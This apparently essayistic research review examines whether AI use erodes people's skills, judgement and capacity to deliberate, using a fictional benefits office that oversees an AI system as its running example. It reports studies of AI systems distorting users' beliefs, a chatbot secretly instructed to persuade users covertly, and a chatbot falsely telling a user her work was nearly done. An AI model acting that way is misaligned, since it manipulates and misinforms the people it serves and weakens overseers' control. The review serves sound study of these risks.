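Suppose a reviewer who has worked with the benefits office's AI system for a year misses the back-pay error. She may have forgotten what late wages look like on a payslip, or, if she joined after the system arrived, she may never have learned. She may also know what to look for, but have accepted the refusal because the system is usually right, or have given up on a long file. The office would record the same missed error in all four cases.

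Researchers have found some evidence for each of these explanations, and people often cite it all together to show that AI weakens judgement. But each explanation needs a different kind of study. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the tool after they have used it, and estimate how they would have scored if they had never used it. An experiment in which people accept wrong advice from an AI system shows that they defer to it, but they might still do as well without it as they did before.

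### Doctors who work without the AI again

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without this software, before and after their clinics began using it. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, as Sánchez reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

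That is a fall of about a fifth among professionals doing their real work. It does not establish that they lost skill, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, whereas in a test with planted errors the examiner knows the right answer to every file. Suppose that doctors always find an adenoma in 70 percent of the patients who have one. If 40.6 percent of patients have one, doctors will find one in 28.4 percent of all colonoscopies. If only 32 percent of later patients have one, that figure drops to 22.4 percent, even though the doctors are just as good. The 70, 40.6 and 32 percent are invented, but an observational study has to rule out changes of this kind. Gan and Gan note that this one cannot by itself separate lost skill from changes in patients, effort or other conditions.

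A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

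| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The last phase did not differ significantly from the first in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Both results could be right. Budzyń's doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after the software is gone. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less far when they used such software. A doctor who carried that habit over to colonoscopies without it would find fewer adenomas, but might soon start searching properly again. This would reassure a hospital that was giving up its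 software, but would be less reassuring for an office whose checker suddenly fails, which is closer to what Budzyń and colleagues measured.

The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss. The software made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so perhaps they largely ignored it and had nothing to unlearn. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and learning from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial was also small, with 13 doctors. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with a rate that fell as low as about 23 percent or rose as high as about 31 percent, so they barely rule out a loss as large as the one in Budzyń's study.

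Other colonoscopy studies tend to support the Norwegian result. Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that detection without the software did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with the software did better in later colonoscopies, though they looked back at the records of only six doctors. Sánchez seems about right to class the evidence of lost skill as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or from designs open to other explanations.

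Aviation has a longer record with automation. Gan and Gan describe simulator evidence that airline pilots who rely on it keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that flying by hand requires. In another study, of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Neither finding proves that automation caused skills to decline. But they are a reason for the benefits office not to assume that a reviewer with 20 years' experience is still its best judge of a difficult file if she hasn't decided any claims by herself recently.

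### Learning something new with AI

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. So far, most such experiments have tested how well people learn something within about an hour. They therefore provide little evidence about whether experienced reviewers lose their skills, and more about whether their replacements will ever become as good.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts and on reading and finding errors in code that uses it.

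Programmers who worked without AI scored 67 percent on the quiz on average, and those who used it scored 50 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the part of the quiz closest to oversight. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

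Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with AI by how they used it.

| How they used the AI | Programmers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
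| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 programmers in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. But Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only who had the AI, and those programmers chose how to use it. The ones who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. Because of this, and because the groups are tiny, the scores are only weak evidence that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

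People told to work without AI may use it anyway, which matters for any office that wants to test people without it. In a pilot study, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the next pilot, about a quarter did, despite a stricter warning.

A larger set of experiments, with 1,222 people, illustrates how much the design can affect the result. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had been given the assistant solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone.

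But Liu and colleagues had excluded participants who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone, but only six of the 191 who had AI, because the AI could solve the problems for people who could not. So they had probably removed the weakest members from only one of the two groups they compared. In the second experiment, they used a short test before the AI appeared to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 against 77 percent), though it remained statistically significant.

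The people who had lost access to the AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment this difference could be due to chance. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping. Part of the effect may therefore be that they stopped trying, and a reviewer who has to justify her decisions might keep going.

As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, results varied with how people used the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. People who had the AI but said they did not use it solved 89 percent. Ignoring an assistant seems unlikely to make anyone better at fractions than never having one, so these people probably differed from the others in some other way, even though the groups had similar scores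 on the easy problems at the start.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate how often people ask for help from how much they work things out alone. They had 124 people put six objects in the right order using a set of clues. In the middle of the session, some could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI reveal where one object belonged. All the groups improved, by 1.95 correct objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with the larger point deduction and 1.32 with the smaller one, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a statistical model, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of times they asked was not associated with how much they improved.

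In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants who could easily get AI help may have gained less skill than they would have without it, but participants did not lose skill they already had. The experiment also supports testing people without the tool, because predictions based on their performance with AI overestimated how well they would do afterwards.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style associated with AI was linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The suggested explanation is that these contests, which do not allow AI, select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practice.

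Some kinds of AI help seem to do less harm than others. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that worked more like a tutor partly avoided this harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find that people's ability without AI is either unchanged or reduced after they use it. It also reports that the result varies a great deal with how the AI help is designed.

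Researchers do not yet know how years of AI use affect most people, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains why this is hard to find out. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' records cover huge numbers of users but do not show what those users could do without AI.

### Following a wrong answer

A reviewer who still has her skills may not use them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave people seven questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Such a question might ask what a hat costs if a hat and a coat cost $110 together and the coat costs $100 more. Many people think of $10, but the answer is $5. Some participants could consult an AI assistant.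 Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant answered 46 percent of the questions correctly. People with the assistant answered 71 percent correctly when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the questions and followed its wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

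The 80 percent figure overstates the effect, because people who worked alone also got more than half of the questions wrong, and many of them would have thought of the assistant's wrong answer anyway. The difference in scores is a better measure. Access to an assistant that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, although people asked it about only 53 percent of those questions. If it affected only the answers of people who asked, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, which is still a lot. People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77 percent on average, compared with 65 for those without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

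People deferred less when they had a reason to be careful. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent among the others. But when the AI was wrong, they still answered only 46 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 64 percent without AI.

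Shaw and Nave's results offer some indirect evidence about lost ability, though they did not set out to measure it. In the second and third experiments, everyone had to answer one randomly placed question without the assistant. People with no time limit or reward got it right 47 percent of the time in the second experiment and 42 percent in the third, close to the 46 percent for people in the first experiment who never had AI. The comparison is rough because Shaw and Nave recruited their participants in different ways, but it gives little sign that a few minutes of deferring to AI made anyone worse at reasoning.

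If reviewers defer to the AI but could still catch its errors, they have kept the capability but stopped using it. This doesn't help a claimant whose claim is wrongly refused, but the office could probably fix the problem faster than if its reviewers had forgotten how to read payslips.

Even experts can defer to AI when they shouldn't. Sánchez describes studies in which people who read mammograms became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and doctors who had received training about AI still followed its wrong advice. People can also make the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. An office that only warns its reviewers against trusting the AI might make this second mistake more common.

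Some people also point to brain activity as evidence that AI weakens thinking. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) as initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have significantly lower brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. Even with a larger sample, lower connectivity while people use AI would not establish how well they could write without it, because it could mean that they are doing less of the work. Similarly, someone who moves boxes with a forklift uses her muscles less than someone who carries them, but to find out whether she has become weaker, one has to see what she can lift without it.

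### What people ask AI to decide for them

Experiments with puzzles and fractions do not reveal what people do with AI in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* looks at this on a much larger scale, with 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers. They used a privacy-preserving tool to search for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Their example is a person who has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

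- *Reality distortion.* The AI leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, when it is home to endangered species.
- *Value judgement distortion.* She knows the facts, but comes to accept under pressure from the AI that economic needs should come first, although this is not what she values.
- *Action distortion.* She knows the facts and what she values, but has no time, so she lets the AI write her public comment, which does not express her view.

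The most common severe problem, severe reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were substantially higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some of these conversations, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, called a partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

These figures count conversations with the potential to cause harm. The researchers usually could not tell what users valued or did next, although some users reported that they had sent an AI-written message and regretted it because it did not sound like them. The study also did not measure abilities, so the woman who lets the AI write her comment may still be able to write one herself. People can lose abilities without losing any power over their lives, as when they forget how to navigate by the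 stars. *Who's in Charge?* therefore counts deskilling as disempowering only if people need the lost skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it.

By that standard, a reviewer who can no longer recognise back pay has been disempowered in her role. The study cannot detect such cases because it examines conversations one at a time and doesn't follow a person for a year to see whether she becomes less able to decide for herself.

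Moderate and severe cases also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. But this trend comes only from conversations that users chose to give feedback on. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. Different people may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust the AI more and told it more about their lives.

Users rated the affected conversations more favourably than average. They may have wanted someone else to decide. But their approval means an AI company cannot rely on user ratings to detect this problem, and may make it worse if it trains its systems to earn good ratings. In a separate test, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering ones.

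In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) address the same concern by testing AI assistants instead of users. They sent 25 language models 3,000 simulated requests to see whether the models ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. Another AI system scored each answer from 0 to 10. In one request, a student asked for guidance on a statistics problem without being told the answer. A response with guiding questions scored 10, and one that explained the answer directly scored 0.

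The models' support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, which the benchmark tests with users who have very unusual values. For instance, a model would lose points for steering a user towards money if she cared more about palindromes.

A good score on this benchmark does not mean users become more capable. The student in the example had asked not to be told the answer, but 61 percent of the participants who used AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they mainly asked for answers. An assistant that teaches well on request would not have helped them much.

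### When people feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day believe that it makes them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, studied through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Several of the researchers work at Google. Most participants felt better able to shape their lives. One woman credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult. A father in Singapore said he had known nothing about support services for his autistic son and could now test whether clinicians were worth their fees.

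These gains often mattered more to people than the AI's mistakes. The woman who had left the cult asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot. A medical student who got a made-up figure when he asked about investments said he had not lost trust in the AI because he had never trusted it.

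These experiences deserve weight even though they are subjective. The father can now question professionals, and people need a similar ability to control AI. At the benefits office, a claimant could use an AI assistant to understand why the office refused her claim and to write an appeal, which might correct more errors than a slightly sharper reviewer would. AI can also make professionals better at their work while they use it. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading the images by 44 percent.

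Still, Beacock and colleagues caution that a feeling of greater agency may not lead to lasting ability. They recruited people who used AI daily, so they would have missed those who had tried it and given up. Some participants worried about themselves, and one man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to work out a simple sum. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with large systems and institutions than in other parts of their lives. Many felt powerless over what AI would do to society, even though they felt more capable at work or at home.

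### From weaker skills to weaker control

Mitchell and colleagues support their view that oversight degrades the overseer by describing shortcuts that experienced programmers take when supervising AI agents, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop. Companies commonly train AI systems on human feedback, so if overseers approve bad actions because they can no longer judge them, the systems may learn to take more such actions.

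This is plausible, but none of the studies above measured whether anyone lost control of an AI system. The doctors who found fewer adenomas could still switch the software off. Conversely, the Australian aged-care assessors who could not override the assessment tool lacked control even when they could see its errors.

How much a loss of skill reduces control depends on whether anyone else can step in and on the minimum level required. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers catch 90 percent of 200 wrongful refusals a week, and their detection rate then falls by the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate in Budzyń's study. They would then catch about 71 percent, and the number of people who wrongly lose their income each week would rise from 20 to about 58. If the board tolerated no more than 30, oversight would fail by the office's own standard, although the board could still end the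 AI's role.

The table separates what researchers have measured from what one has to infer.

| Outcome | What the evidence shows | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term performance with AI | AI helps people when it is right and harms them when it is wrong (Shaw and Nave). It also helps professionals find more cancers (Sánchez). | Strong, from randomised experiments, though the evidence on wrong advice comes largely from short puzzles |
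| Short-term performance just after using AI | People do somewhat worse without it (Shen and Tamkin; Liu and colleagues), apparently because some let it do the work. | Fairly strong for the average effect, weak for the role of how people use it |
| Lasting skill | Detection fell in one observational study of colonoscopy and did not change significantly in a later trial (Pedersen and colleagues). | Weak and mixed, with few studies that last longer than a day |
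| Control itself | AI sometimes takes over personal decisions (*Who's in Charge?*), but no study here measured whether people became less able to change or stop an AI system. | An inference from the other rows, which depends on the minimum level and on who else could step in |

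## Measuring whether people still deliberate

Control could fail even if every reviewer in the benefits office kept her judgement, because some problems only become visible when people compare what they know. If the AI system wrongly refuses 100 people a week over back pay (an invented figure), each of the 40 reviewers sees two or three of those refusals. If each reviewer corrects the ones she sees, assumes they were flukes and never mentions them, nobody will notice the pattern.

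The board then has to compare aims. One member may care most about fast payment, another about claimants who lose their homes because of a mistake, and a third about fraud. They have to agree on what the AI may decide. A country that sets limits on AI faces the same task with millions of people.

The ability to deliberate has at least five parts that someone could observe:

- *Giving reasons.* A board member says why people should decide all claims with irregular income.
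- *Answering opposing reasons.* She responds to the objection that this would delay payments.
- *Changing one's mind for a reason.* She revises her view and can say which fact or argument led her to do so.
- *Hearing varied views.* She meets reasons that she would not have thought of herself.
- *Being heard.* Her colleagues take in what she says well enough to repeat it.

### Scoring speeches

Steenbergen and three other political scientists developed a widely used measure of deliberation, the Discourse Quality Index, which *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) explains in detail. The index is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should find rules by giving and criticising reasons, and that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect can accept its consequences.

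Coders divide the transcript of a debate into speeches and score each one that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what someone should or should not decide. They judge seven things:

| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: she can speak normally |
| Level of justification | 0: she gives no reason | 3: she gives at least two complete reasons |
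| Content of justification | 0: she appeals to the interests of a group | 2: she appeals to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: she makes only negative remarks | 2: she makes at least one positive remark |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0: she makes only negative remarks | 2: she makes at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: she ignores them | 3: she explicitly values them |
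| Constructive politics | 0: she sticks to her position | 2: she proposes a compromise on the matter at hand |

A reason is complete if the speaker connects it to her demand. "People should decide these claims, because the system is terrible" would probably get a 1 for justification. She gets a 2 if she explains that the system wrongly counts a single payment as monthly income, so people who qualify are turned down.

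Researchers then add up the scores for categories that vary and tend to rise and fall together. Steenbergen and colleagues tried this on 56 relevant speeches from a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons. Two independent coders agreed on 461 of 504 judgements. Each speech got a total from 0 to 6 for justification, respect for groups and appeals to the common good. The total left out constructive politics because all 56 speeches scored 0 in that category. The debate therefore averaged about 4 out of 6 even though nobody proposed a compromise.

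Habermas also thought that people who deliberate must mean what they say. Steenbergen and colleagues leave sincerity out of the index because coders cannot observe it. This was a small gap in 2003, when politicians who didn't write their own speeches needed another person to write them. Now anyone can have an AI system write a speech that gives two complete reasons and replies graciously to the other side, and that speech will get full marks on the index.

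The index also lacks a minimum acceptable score. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research on deliberation has not produced threshold values for high and low quality. A board could compare its own meetings over time, but it could not tell from a score of 4 whether its members deliberate well enough to control anything.

Coding speeches by hand is slow, and AI can now do some of it. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Feiyang Liu, 2026) compared how two people and a group of four language models scored 200 speeches from the House of Commons. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two people was 0.78 for justification and 0.94 for respect towards groups. Agreement between the models and one of those people was 0.74 and 0.89. For counterarguments, agreement was only 0.48 in both comparisons, so even trained people often disagree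 about whether a speaker has answered her opponents. This is unfortunate because speakers have to answer their opponents for a debate to be a deliberation rather than a series of speeches.

### Rating whole countries

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg measures deliberation in whole countries. Its deliberative component index combines experts' answers to five questions about a country in a given year:

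- Do political leaders give reasons for important policy changes?
- Do they appeal to the common good?
- Do they acknowledge and respect counterarguments?
- How widely do they consult?
- How far do ordinary people take part in public discussion?

The question about reasons uses much the same four levels as the Discourse Quality Index. A statistical model turns the experts' answers into a score from 0 to 1, adjusting for experts who mark more strictly than others.

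More than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to V-Dem's ratings, which now run to the end of 2025. *The Wire*, an Indian news site, reports that India ranks 100th out of 179 countries on the deliberative component index and 105th for liberal democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which mostly concerns liberal democracy, reports that freedom of expression is getting worse in 44 countries, compared with seven in 2005.

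A fall in a country's deliberation score would be weak evidence about AI. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, and the governments of 32 of them censor the media. In the United States, the score for the legislature's power to constrain the executive fell by a third in 2025. Either change could damage public discussion even without chatbots. Our World in Data's *Deliberative political institutions index (central estimate)* (2026) covers 1900 to 2025, so one can compare the years before and after chatbots. This helps only a little, because chatbots spread across most of the world at about the same time, leaving few unaffected countries for comparison.

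V-Dem's index also mostly describes leaders. If ministers began reading out polished justifications written by AI, the score might rise even while citizens stopped arguing with each other.

The Discourse Quality Index has a similar problem, since an election or a different topic could also change a parliament's scores. Researchers could isolate AI's effect by randomly assigning groups to deliberate with or without it and then coding both sets of transcripts. They would also need to measure what transcripts leave out, as this table shows.

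| Part of the capability | Discourse Quality Index | V-Dem's index |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Yes, for each speech | Yes, for leaders |
| Answering opposing reasons | Yes, but coders often disagree | Yes, for leaders |
| Changing one's mind for a reason | No, only offers of compromise | No |
| Hearing varied views | No | Partly, through how widely leaders consult |
| Being heard | Only whether interruptions disturb a speaker | Partly, through public participation |

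### How well AI persuades people

Neither instrument measures changes of mind, but experiments on persuasion do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the proposal in writing, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The table compares their change of opinion with that of people who chatted about something non-political.

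| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and been paid for about eight hours of preparation. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

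AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a study of 19,145 participants, found that leading AI models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

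But these experiments paid people to have a conversation that they might never have had otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

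- One group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- Another used the ordinary chatbot.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

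One open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a finer scale made from three questions, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, just large enough to distinguish from zero.

Forty percent of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage economic topics. This explains only part of the covert chatbot's weaker effect, because they estimate that the covert arguments had only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect even on people who received them. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably less persuasive than an open argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were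 less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about the danger that a company could quietly change what millions of people think by altering its chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring for the benefits office, because a board member who asks an AI assistant whether to let the AI system keep deciding irregular incomes has started a long conversation on that subject. The 21 points may be a better guide to her case than the 1 point, although she would probably know more about benefits than most people know about basic income.

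### When being persuaded is a loss

Suppose the board member opposed human review of irregular incomes before this conversation and supports it afterwards. She may have learned how often employers pay wages late, in which case she has deliberated well. If a test counted every change of mind as manipulation, people who never listen would get the best scores.

A test of deliberation should measure whether a person responds to how good the reasons are. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study apparently did not. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (0.05). False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

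An office could measure this ability directly by giving people a mixture of sound and unsound reasons about a fictional office, so that no real decision depended on them:

*discernment = change after sound reasons − change after unsound reasons*

Suppose one group's opinions move 12 points after sound reasons and 11 after unsound ones, while another's move 7 and 1. The second group is more discerning, with a difference of 6 points compared with 1 for the first, even though the first looks more open-minded. Persuasion experiments that report only total movement cannot show this difference in discernment.

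Discernment also depends on the conditions in which people encounter an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. In capability theory, time to think of objections is an environmental conversion factor. Their participants also faced the persuader alone, whereas a board member can ask a colleague whether the figures are right. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about groups that discuss a question before they decide.

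Whether a change of opinion lasts is not a reliable test of whether people deliberated. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People may have reconsidered, or they may have forgotten the good reasons along with the bad. Either way, the effect would not fade in time if the board voted the next morning.

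Confidence is just as hard to interpret. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less sure of their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to make them more sure did not do so. A board member who becomes less sure of her beliefs may be more willing to listen to her colleagues. She may also be less able to say what she values, which is another capability that control depends on. Researchers would have to ask her what she now doubts and why to find out which has happened.

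### AI that supports discussion and AI that replaces it

AI can also help people to deliberate. An early example is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. People write down their opinions, the machine drafts statements that the group might accept, and people criticise the drafts. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants often preferred its statements to ones by human mediators. That is an achievement, but people can like a statement without having understood those who disagreed with it.

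More recent work pays closer attention to this difference. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should make it easier for people to exchange reasons, but should not reach conclusions for them. It describes an experiment in which AI suggested rephrasings to people in a political argument, which improved mutual understanding without shifting their policy views. In another, AI only asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position, and they became less extreme. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) presents a tool that turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments, so that people can continue the discussion later.

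Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers agreement in what people have already said from AI that generates agreement by writing something new. The Habermas Machine seems to fall between the two, because it writes the statement but people supply the opinions and criticism.

Their case rests on what people gain by taking part, such as understanding opponents better and sometimes changing their own minds. Anthis and colleagues argue that most people will never take part in most decisions, because they lack the time, the technical knowledge or, for some questions, permission to see confidential information. They therefore go further and propose AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf.

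They had 746 people help to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants were more satisfied the more directly they were involved:

| Method | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discussing the budget themselves with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Having an agent interview them and argue for them | 6.9 |
| Telling a single AI system what they wanted | 6.1 |

Participants thought it about as fair to have an agent argue for them as to argue themselves. Their preferred budgets changed by 13.9 percentage points on average when an agent took their place, and by 15.4 when they took part. Some of this change may come from answering the same question twice, so the difference between the two numbers is more informative than either alone. That difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Participants did not talk to another person in any of the three methods,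 so the experiment cannot show how agents compare with ordinary deliberation.

The agents also brought a new kind of inequality. In thousands of simulated discussions, agents had more influence over the final budget when they were instructed to write at length or to cooperate less. One participant complained that their agent was "steamrolled". People who know how to instruct an agent could thus gain power over people who do not, much as confident speakers do in a town hall.

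For the benefits office, I think the argument favours using agents to represent claimants but not to replace board members. An agent could represent thousands of claimants who would otherwise have no say, and someone on the board could read its reports. But suppose a board member tells her agent that she wants claimants to get their money quickly, and another agent then mentions that employers often pay wages late. Her agent has to guess whether this would have changed her mind, because she wasn't there to hear it. If the agents also run on the AI model that the board is supposed to control, the board loses its independent check. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

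### Whether the range of arguments is narrowing

If many people get their arguments from a few AI models, they may come to hold a narrower range of views, or give the same reasons for them. Most of the available evidence is about what AI systems write. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which AI summaries systematically underrepresented minority opinions and varied with the order in which the AI received the opinions. Anthis and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which AI agents with different political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leaning as they debated.

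Anthis and colleagues had a similar problem. In 1,000 simulated discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the agents agreed so readily that the discussions ended at the earliest possible round. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to switch the task to dividing a fixed budget.

None of this establishes that people's own opinions have narrowed. To find out, researchers would have to collect people's reasons before and after they start using AI, and compare them with similar people who do not use it. They could then calculate the effective number of arguments:

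*N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)*

Here *p₁* is the share of people whose main reason is the first argument, *p₂* the share for the second, and so on. *N* is 7 if seven board members each give a different reason, and 1 if they all give the same one. If two members mention delays, two mention homelessness, and the other three each give a reason of their own, *N* is 49/11, or about 4.5. If five mention administrative accuracy and the other two each give a reason of their own, *N* is 49/27, or about 1.8.

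Someone has to decide which reasons count as the same. A fall in *N* is not always bad, because deliberation should eliminate some arguments, for example when a member learns that her figures were wrong. A low *N* before anyone has spoken is more worrying, because people then have fewer new reasons to hear from each other.

### One board, two meetings

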